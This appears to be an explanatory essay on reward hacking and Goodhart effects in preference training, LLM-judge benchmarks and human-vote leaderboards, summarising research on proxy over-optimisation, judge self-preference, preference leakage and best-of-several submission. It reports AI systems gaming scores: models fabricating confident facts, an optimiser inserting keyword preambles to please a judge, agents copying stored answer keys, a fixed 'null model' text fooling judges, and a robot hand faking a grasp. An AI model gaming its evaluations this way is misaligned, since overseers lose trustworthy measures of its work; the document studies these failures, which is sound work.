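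A plateau still leaves much of the score empty. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match:

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

At the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of models. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The developer would have seen steady progress throughout, even though real improvement stopped well before the end.

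The average gold score also did not reflect serious damage. The two proxies had learned from the same labels and were equally accurate on unseen pairs, at about 80%, but they had different weaknesses. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, towns and laws in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained against it often explained how to look up a fact instead of stating it. A Llama model trained this way answered 2% of simple factual questions correctly, down from 35% before training.

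Neither proxy checked facts, so an agreeable wrong answer scored about as well as one that resisted the user's suggestion. Yet training did not make the models noticeably more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies behaviour the reward model scores more highly and does not change behaviour that doesn't affect the score. This fits the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), where training makes a behaviour more common if it is already more common among high-scoring answers.

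The effect of formatting, for example, depended on the proxy and on whether the model was trained. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain when a Qwen model trained against a Qwen proxy, and at most 4% with the Llama proxy. When the researchers only selected among the untrained Qwen model's answers, formatting accounted for none of the gain, so the model had learned the habit during training. They found a similar pattern in three published model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed level while the developers trained on answers that a program could verify.

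Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines in direct preference optimisation when models move far from their starting point. But true quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that always overrates answers by the same amount ranks them perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common.

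More votes help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Drift beyond about ln M therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons the formula fitted the data closely, explaining about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A reward model again supplied the labels, so Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the formula with human voters.

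### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether any imperfect measure, or proxy, can be safe to optimise. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A chatbot's policy is in effect the probability of each possible answer. Under their strict definition, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that one has the higher proxy score and the other has the higher true value. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

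Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because a higher proxy score never means a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. They conclude that a proxy can leave things out only if everything it omits, taken together, matters less than any one thing it includes. Preference scores are unlikely to meet that condition, because accuracy can matter more than everything a quick vote captures.

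The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. A chatbot can mix its answers in any proportion, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.9 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. But always giving the middle answer has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.5, while giving the best answer 70% of the time and the worst 30% averages 0.7 on both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true value.

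Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every mixture of policies is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. If the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy exists, except in one degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified.

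The definition is deliberately strict, since a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near that pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a milder definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true goal under the starting policy, and counts a proxy as hackable if fully optimising it leaves the system worse than at the start. By this definition, the models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did not fail on average, because their gold scores ended higher than they began. The milder definition is closer to what a developer needs to know, but a model whose last thousand training steps achieved nothing would also pass.

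El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the proxy's errors, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The strong form is more likely when the tail is heavy, which means that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so.

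The penalty for drift can also fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, reports that penalising KL divergence does not mitigate such errors, and is cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². It then overrates one answer in 100 million by more than 10,000 points. If a model learns to give such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 100 points or more. Quality barely changes, because the other 99% of its answers are the same as before. The model's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.13, less than that from picking the better of two answers. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, giving such answers 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 500,000, which any ordinary KL penalty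 would prevent.

This danger applies to reward models used in training, whose scores usually have no upper limit. A leaderboard's win rate can't exceed 100%, so no single answer can distort it in this way. The danger also depends on whether training can find such rare answers. The plateau that Wang and colleagues observed suggests that their training didn't find them, at least with small models and 600 training steps.

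### What averaging hides

A judge can agree well with people overall and still be poor at choosing between two answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded answers to 5,000 Arena prompts. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would accept. But when used to pick the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect selection would have.

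The judge agreed with the reference scores mostly because some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and both scored those answers low. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different grades, so two thirds of the pairs tied. Asking it to compare two answers directly worked much better, raising the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of matched pairs. A developer who plans to optimise against a judge should test it on answers to the same prompt, because optimisation works on the differences between those answers.

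Averaging votes across people also hides how much each answer helps or harms them. Suppose 100 people ask for a fasting plan. Answer A is short and cheerful, and answer B adds a warning that the plan is dangerous for people with a certain illness. Sixty people are healthy and slightly prefer A. The other 40 have the illness and could come to serious harm by following A. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each healthy person and 20 points less to each ill person, choosing A over B lowers the group's total by 740 points. Yet A wins 60% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes learns to score it higher.

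The votes don't record who was ill or how much the choice mattered to them. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell called such missing information "hidden context". They showed that when it is missing, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that is equivalent to ranking each answer by its average win rate against all the alternatives.

Under this rule, the result depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If we add answer C, which has the same warning as B but rambles, the healthy people rank the answers A, B, C, and the ill people rank them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% and now comes first. The harm to the ill people is the same as before. B moved ahead of A only because someone added a weak answer that everyone ranks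 below B.

Even if the training data included more about the voters, a single score per answer would still have to favour one group. A chatbot could serve both groups by asking about the illness first, but this might not win votes, because the question delays the answer that the healthy majority wants.

### Whether preference is itself the goal

A defender of preference scores can object that none of this counts as gaming. People use chatbots to get answers they like, so if they like lists and a confident tone, a model that supplies them serves them well. On this view, "true quality" is only the critic's taste.

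Even if preference is the goal, the objection justifies relying on votes, not on models that imitate them. Gao and colleagues' gold score represented the judges' preferences, with no separate standard of truth, yet training on a proxy for those preferences eventually lowered it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models chose jargon that most people had rejected. Even a developer who cared only about pleasing users would have reason to fix both problems.

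Votes can also be mistaken by the voter's own standards. Someone who judges an answer quickly may judge it differently after running the code, checking the source or following the advice. The online workers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked more errors when an answer sounded confident. They weren't knowingly accepting those errors in exchange for confidence, because they hadn't seen them. A reasonable test of a vote is whether the voter would stand by it after learning what a check would have revealed.

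Gao and colleagues treat this gap between labels and real intentions as a second source of over-optimisation, which their experiment doesn't capture. They mention an earlier project in which people chose between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges chose the clips that looked like success, but would have chosen differently if they had seen a second camera angle.

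The objection still holds for many of the things people ask chatbots for. If someone prefers one joke to another, or a warmer tone in a birthday message, no later check will show that they were wrong. Some users also want a quick draft even though they know it contains mistakes. In these cases, a model that learns what people like has improved, and correcting the score for style would leave out part of what they wanted.

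Relying on considered judgments also has a risk, because someone must decide which judgments count as considered. An expert who marks down every informal answer may be enforcing a professional habit rather than correcting a mistake. The case for overruling a vote is therefore strongest when the voter would accept the evidence against it, such as evidence that the code doesn't run or a citation doesn't exist.

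## How automatic judges are exploited and whom they favour

An LLM judge responds in seconds, so a developer can run thousands of comparisons in an afternoon and learn which answers it favours far more easily than with human voters. The developer can then adapt a model to the judge without improving the model's answers.

### Writing to suit a known judge

Li and colleagues tested this kind of strategic adaptation with the judge profiles they had fitted by regression. In their first experiment, which involved no training, they gave four chat models a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user doesn't see) asking for the three properties that a particular judge liked most on that kind of task. In a separate run, the prompt asked for the three it liked least. The judge then scored the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each judged answers to the full set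 of prompts, and two of the researchers judged answers to a sample of 80.

The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, compared with the same model without a system prompt. In each cell, the first figure is for the liked properties and the second for the disliked ones.

| Model | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Researchers judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +12.88 / −3.20 | −0.57 / −5.10 | +3.75 / −2.50 |
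| Qwen-72B-Chat | +14.47 / −2.02 | +0.71 / −0.42 | 0.00 / −5.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +28.83 / −0.69 | +2.76 / −3.12 | +1.25 / −20.00 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | +31.94 / +2.04 | +0.76 / −27.92 | 0.00 / −15.00 |

In the paper's headline result, a few words about style in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's score by 31.94 points, from 50.00 to 81.94. It started at exactly 50 because the reference answers were its own, so 81.94 means it beat its unprompted answers about four times in five. But the judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker of the two judges. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the largest gain was 2.76 points, and Llama-2-70B-Chat's score fell.

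The gains with human judges are too small to count as evidence. Each of the 80 prompts counts for 1.25 points, so the largest gain is three prompts, which could easily be chance. The losses are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 19 of the 80 comparisons without a system prompt and only 3 when the system prompt asked for properties that people dislike.

With the better judges, models lost points much more easily than they gained them. One likely reason is that developers had already trained these models on human preferences, so asking for more of the same had little left to add. Another is that GPT-4-Turbo usually gives the most weight to severe errors, and telling a model to avoid errors doesn't give it the knowledge to do so, while any model can follow an instruction to write worse. The paper's headline figure for MT-Bench, a change of 0.59 on the ten-point scale, was also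 a fall. The largest rise from a system prompt was 0.37.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues changed the models themselves. They used the regression formula for each judge to predict which answer in a pair the judge would choose, and dropped pairs where the predicted probability was between 35% and 65%. They then used direct preference optimisation to train two small models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, on the remaining labelled pairs, about 4,000 per judge.

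The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.5% to 17.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and from 3.1% to 4.1% with GPT-4-Turbo. On MT-Bench, the smaller model gained about 0.7 points with either judge, more than any system prompt had achieved, while the larger one gained at most 0.14. Training on reversed labels lowered both models' scores by 0.9 to 1.0 points. The formula had captured something stable about each judge, since the benchmarks' prompts to the judges were worded quite differently from those Li and colleagues had used to collect the preferences.

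These experiments had no separate measure of quality. The Alpaca models were weak to begin with, and labels that favour responses with fewer severe errors may have taught them something useful. The results show that a known judge's score can change a lot, especially if the judge is weak, but not how much of that change reflected better quality.

### Optimisers that find the judge's tastes by themselves

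Wahi, whose grader kept its empty instructions because they lowered the measured error, also describes a case with a separate check on quality. A language model reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings. An LLM judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, while a second model, the optimiser, kept rewriting the first model's instructions to raise its score. The judge happened to give a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser made the reviewing model open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them.

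The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding actual defects. The optimiser found the keywords by trial and error, without being given them, whereas Li and colleagues had to label thousands of answers to find out what their judges favoured.

Wahi's judges also had weaknesses that an optimiser could exploit in the same way. One program had a loop that kept allocating memory without releasing it, a fault that crashes a system under sustained use. The judge praised the tidy code and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and described its error handling as defensive. Because the judge's mistakes tended to favour code that looked professional, an optimiser could raise the score by improving names and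 comments without fixing the faults.

After four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring instructions, including explicit limits on the score for known faults, its exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement then rose to 51.9% when Wahi required the judge to write its reasons before its score. These figures are tentative because experts had scored only 15 of the 54 code collections, and a model calibrated on those scores had supplied the reference scores for the other 39.

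Instead of using persuasion, some agents found stored files that contained the expected answers and copied them. One system scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts this way, but only 68.1% in a sealed environment. The copying was discovered because one test case had a faulty answer key that listed a full stop as a serious violation, and the agent gave that answer, which no honest reviewer would have done. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the percentages are rough, but differences of 30 or 50 points are much larger than the one-case variation Wahi saw between repeated runs.

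### A fixed text that beat the leading models

A developer can also exploit how the judge processes its input, without appealing to its preferences. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every prompt. The text doesn't answer any of the prompts, so a person would not choose it. The researchers could query GPT-4 while developing the text, but they assumed the benchmark prompts were secret and used other prompts instead.

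They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. The last is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which an LLM judge compares each answer with one by an early version of GPT-4. The judge in all three tests was the version of GPT-4-Turbo that had hardly responded to Li and colleagues' system prompts.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
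| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first round | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers also submitted fixed texts that praised themselves or asked to win, but the judge preferred these to the reference answers less than 1% of the time. The successful text interfered with how the judge processed the comparison, so its success depended little on the judge's preferences about writing. AlpacaEval's correction for length, which its designers had added to make gaming harder, raised the null model's score because the text was short.

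The flaw is more like a security hole than a bias. A benchmark's operators can close a particular hole, and anyone who read the submitted answers would notice this trick at once, although Zheng and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a language model to write less obvious versions. The result still weakens the usual argument for automatic benchmarks, which is that their rankings correlate highly with Arena's. Researchers calculated those correlations on models that answered the questions, so a high correlation gives no protection against a model that submits text designed to fool the judge instead.

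### How current judges perform

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo are now old models, and their successors are less biased towards long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting 541,000 judgments. This bias was below 0.011 for every model, whereas papers from 2023 had reported effects of 20% to 40%. If that holds in ordinary use, padding an answer will raise its score much less with a current judge than it did with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

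The same tests showed that judges look more reliable than they are. Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with the reference verdict, but some of that agreement is luck. A judge that agrees on 65% of two-way choices, where guessing would give 50%, has covered only 30% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance in this way lowered the agreement figures for all 21 models by 33 to 41 percentage points. A model's rank among the judges also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one kind of test may be a poor choice for another.

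*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces software for testing judges, reports that minor changes in formatting or wording could still mislead them and that no set-up was robust throughout. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), judges compared two identical answers, where the only correct verdict is a tie. A useful judge must seldom pick a winner in this test, and must still recognise the better answer when the two differ. In the main study, of 102 test items, the judge met the first condition but not the second. Other configurations met the second, but there was not enough evidence that they met the first.

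A judge that gives the same verdict after a harmless change, such as reformatting an answer, may still fail against text designed to confuse it. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises companies to audit their LLM judges. Google still lists a preference for long answers among the possible biases, and warns that judges can miss unsafe answers and may give higher scores to related models.

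### Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Evidence for it dates back to models from 2023. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish, with better than chance accuracy, their own texts from those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own texts grew in proportion.

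It is hard to tell whether a judge favours its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Every study therefore needs a standard for how often the judge should have chosen its own answers, and much of the disagreement in the 2026 evidence comes from studies choosing different standards.

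LLM judges favour their own answers. Arena compared them with human voters and reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, that model would choose them in 68%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight current models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Each model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, placed its own answer higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 positions on average.

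Both results matter to a developer whose model competes against the judge's, but neither requires the judge to recognise its own writing. The tendencies that lead a model to write in a certain style, or to treat a certain medical claim as true, may also lead it to prefer answers with the same style or claim.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant and found more mixed results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal answers by others. It saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

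The researchers subtracted a baseline taken from pairs of equal answers by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Altogether, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way.

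The baseline does less than Yang and colleagues claim. They take one answer in each outside pair as the target and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. Since either answer can be the target, the result should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose choice depends on the order, but not for a preference for a certain style. A model that tends to pick answers with lists, and also writes lists, will still appear to favour itself. A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair either. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but its baseline of 0.7% implies that in all but about 1.4% of outside pairs, its choice depended on which answer came first.

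Other controlled tests found little or no self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points higher on average than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. These raw gaps mix bias with real differences between the answers, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for those differences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family. After subtracting the ratings that humans and unrelated judges gave the same answers, it found effects indistinguishable from zero in three families, at most 0.035 standard deviations.

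### Separating self-preference from confusion

The most careful control comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Earlier studies had looked at questions that the judge itself got wrong and counted each vote for its own wrong answer as bias. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. The researchers separated the two explanations as follows:

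1. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and a competing model's answer was better. For mathematics and code, a program could check this.
2. They showed the judge both answers and recorded the probability it gave to a vote for its own.
3. They replaced the judge's answer with a wrong or inferior answer to the same question from a third model, kept the competitor's answer, and recorded the probability again.
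4. They subtracted the second probability from the first and averaged the differences over all the questions.

Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 48% of the time. Only 2 percentage points can then be due to authorship, because the judge would have chosen a wrong answer 48% of the time anyway.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way and attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. In 44% of the experiments, self-preference vanished or turned negative, meaning the judge favoured another model's answer over its own. The judges were about as unsure of their verdicts on their own answers as on another model's. The 89.6% is an average that includes reductions of more than 100%, which come from the negative cases. Capping these at 100% would lower the average only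 to about 85%.

The remaining bias varies by model. On a set of mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-2-27B scored its own wrong answers only 1.4 points higher than other models' wrong answers, while Qwen2.5-72B scored its own 20 points higher. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Llama-3.3-70B scored its own wrong answers 23 points higher. Bias tended to remain after the control in larger models, which developers would be more likely to pick as judges.

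The judges in these experiments are several generations old. No program can check answers for translation or general helpfulness, so other language models decided which answer was better. Another model's wrong answer might also have been less convincing than the judge's own. But when the researchers used only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

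A benchmark's operator has reason to worry about both explanations. A confused judge gives credit for any model's errors on hard questions, so scores on those questions carry little information, while a self-preferring judge gives extra credit to its own model. Roytburg and colleagues' result suggests that the first problem is larger, but Arena's comparison with human voters suggests that the judge's own model still has an advantage.

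Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by hiding who wrote each answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but it came back when they removed the differences in style more completely. One possible explanation is that the judge then compares content, and it tends to agree with its own answer.

### Favouring models trained on the judge's writing

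If judges favour writing like their own, a model can benefit by learning to write like the judge. Many developers train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call it preference leakage when the judge overrates the student because the judge is related to the stronger model. The judge and the stronger model may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or they may belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT.

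To measure how much judges favour models trained on their own answers, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then compared the copies on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with each of the three larger models as judge. They calculated a leakage score for every pair of students. For each student, they took its win rate when its own teacher judged, subtracted the average of its win rates under the pair's two teachers, and divided the difference by that average. They then averaged the two students' results to get the score.

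Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, and Gemini picks its own student over GPT-4o's 60% of the time. Each student then has a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other, an average of 50%. Its own teacher's figure is 10 points above that average, and 10 is 20% of 50, so the leakage score is 20%. If both teachers gave each student the same win rate, the score would be zero.

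| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B as student | Qwen-2.5-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Better training data can't explain the high scores, because a better student would win with both judges. But the low scores for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 could mean either that neither judge favours its own student, or that their preferences are so similar that each favours the other's student just as much. The measure detects only disagreement between judges, so it would miss any bias they share.

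Leakage grew as more of the training data came from a model related to the judge, and as the two models were more closely related. Within each model series tested in several sizes, the smallest student showed the most leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features that recur throughout the teacher's answers, such as formatting. The bias was also stronger on subjective questions, where the judge has less to go on besides style.

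This may be the most convenient method for a developer who wants a high score, because it requires no hidden prompt or attack on the judge. Training on a leading model's answers is common and often does improve the student, so the developer may not even know that part of the gain comes from the judge's bias. An outsider would find it hard to check, because most developers don't disclose their training data. The judge can't be relied on to detect it either, since the researchers found that judges had trouble recognising their own students' answers.

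### Whether several judges give independent opinions

Benchmark designers often respond to these problems by using a panel of judges. That works well if the judges make different mistakes, because averaging cancels them. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, then n judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and even a thousand would be worth no more than two.

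Li and colleagues' comparison of 32 language models gives some idea of how varied a panel can be. They measured the similarity of two models by correlating their weights for 29 properties and averaging over the kinds of task, so that 1 means identical priorities. The average similarity was 0.83 among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, 0.88 among those with more than 30 billion, and 0.74 between the two groups.

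A model's maker mattered much less. Similarity averaged 0.81 both within a series, such as Llama-2 or Qwen, and between different series. Choosing judges from several companies is the usual way to make a panel diverse, but here it would have added almost no diversity. Mixing large and small models would have added a little, but would have meant including weaker judges. Human voters and GPT-4-Turbo judged differently from most of the other models, so a majority vote of the panel would mainly have reflected what the models had in common.

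These similarities describe priorities rather than errors, so they can't go straight into the formula. Judges that all dislike severe errors will agree because they are right. Separating shared taste from shared knowledge requires questions without a correct answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba to choose between pairs of numbers, names and invented cities. All five favoured the larger number, choosing it 70% to 79% of the time. They all also leaned towards baby names popular in 2020 and away from those popular in 1960.

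Other quirks were not shared. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, while the other models did so 51% to 57% of the time. A panel would dilute a habit like that, but it would not reduce the shared preference for large numbers. Choosing a number is very different from judging an essay, so these results don't show how large the shared bias is on real benchmarks. They do show that models from competing companies share some arbitrary preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, also cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when the answers are not their own.

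The same question arises when developers take their training goal from a language model's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. An aligned model, which its developer has trained to be helpful and harmless, may not supply better preferences than a raw model, which has only learned to predict text. Li and colleagues compared ten raw models with their aligned versions. In nine pairs, the average similarity of the two models' preferences was between 0.84 and 0.96. The tenth, Llama-2-7B, had no consistent preferences to compare.

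Alignment training left the models' preferences much the same but made them far stronger. For Llama-2-70B, the average gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" grew from 0.68 to 4.06. A gap of 0.68 gives the favoured answer a probability of about 66%, and a gap of 4.06 gives it about 98%.

These models date from 2023, and a correlation over 29 weights can stay high even if the harmlessness weight changes a lot. Still, the result gives a developer reason to check where an LLM judge's preferences come from before using them as a goal. If they come mostly from the text that all large models learn from, additional judges will share them. If a developer trains a new model on the judging panel's choices and adds it to the panel, agreement among the judges will rise without any new evidence about what people want.

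## How developers and voters distort leaderboards of human votes

Human voters are harder to exploit than an LLM judge, but they compare only the models the site shows them. Developers decide which models to submit and what to train them on, Arena decides how often each model appears, and a small group of voters can try to raise one model's rank. Any of these can change a model's rank without a matching change in its quality.

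Most of the evidence about developers comes from Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed six of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer can test several versions of a model in private and release the one that scored best. That score will usually be too high, even if the versions are identical, because the highest of several noisy ratings is probably a lucky one.

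Singh and colleagues calculate that after n votes in evenly matched battles, the typical error in a rating is about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. If voters also like some versions better than others, the scores spread out further:

spread of scores = √(spread of true ratings² + 6.3²)

On average, the best score exceeds the average score by this spread times a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions. The factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The table gives the resulting lead in points. The last column assumes the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from the study's appendix.

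| Versions tested | Identical versions | Versions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 |

The two sides mostly agree on how much luck can raise a score. For fifty identical versions, Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that runs a little high, and LMArena estimates about 11. LMArena correctly adds that the effect fades as new votes come in after the release, but it fades slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. A lucky lead of 14 points after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 8 or 9 after 2,000 new votes, and to about 1 after 30,000.

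They disagree much more about versions that differ. According to the study's list of findings, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but according to its main text and appendix, testing twenty adds about 50. LMArena objected to the 100-point figure because the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The objection is fair, because a gain of 100 points from ten versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems large for versions of one model. A gain of 50 points from twenty versions would require only about 27.

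Singh and colleagues also ran a test on Arena itself in March 2025. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

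The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in internal tests. The two versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is larger than chance alone would usually produce, and it fits the study's 50-point estimate better than its 100-point one. But a single pair is weak evidence of how much versions of a model typically differ.

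LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The last column of the table partly supports this, since about 91% of the winner's lead there reflects voters' real preference for that version. But the developer chose that version for its appeal to Arena's voters, who give factual errors little weight, and a rival that tests only one version gets no such gain. In one of the study's simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models ranked above its rival because only it could choose among several versions.

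Some of this inflation exists even when nobody tests in private, because the top model on any leaderboard is probably both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies this "winner's curse" on benchmarks of fixed tasks by repeatedly splitting each benchmark in half at random, ranking the models on one half and checking their scores on the other. A statistical correction removed most of the average inflation. A similar correction for Arena would require the scores of every version that competed, including those that developers withdrew.

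### Who tests in private

Arena doesn't publish a list of private versions, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. These attributions are approximate because a model can give the wrong developer, and the researchers could not identify 14 private models. The period included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, so Meta may look more unusual than it would in another quarter.

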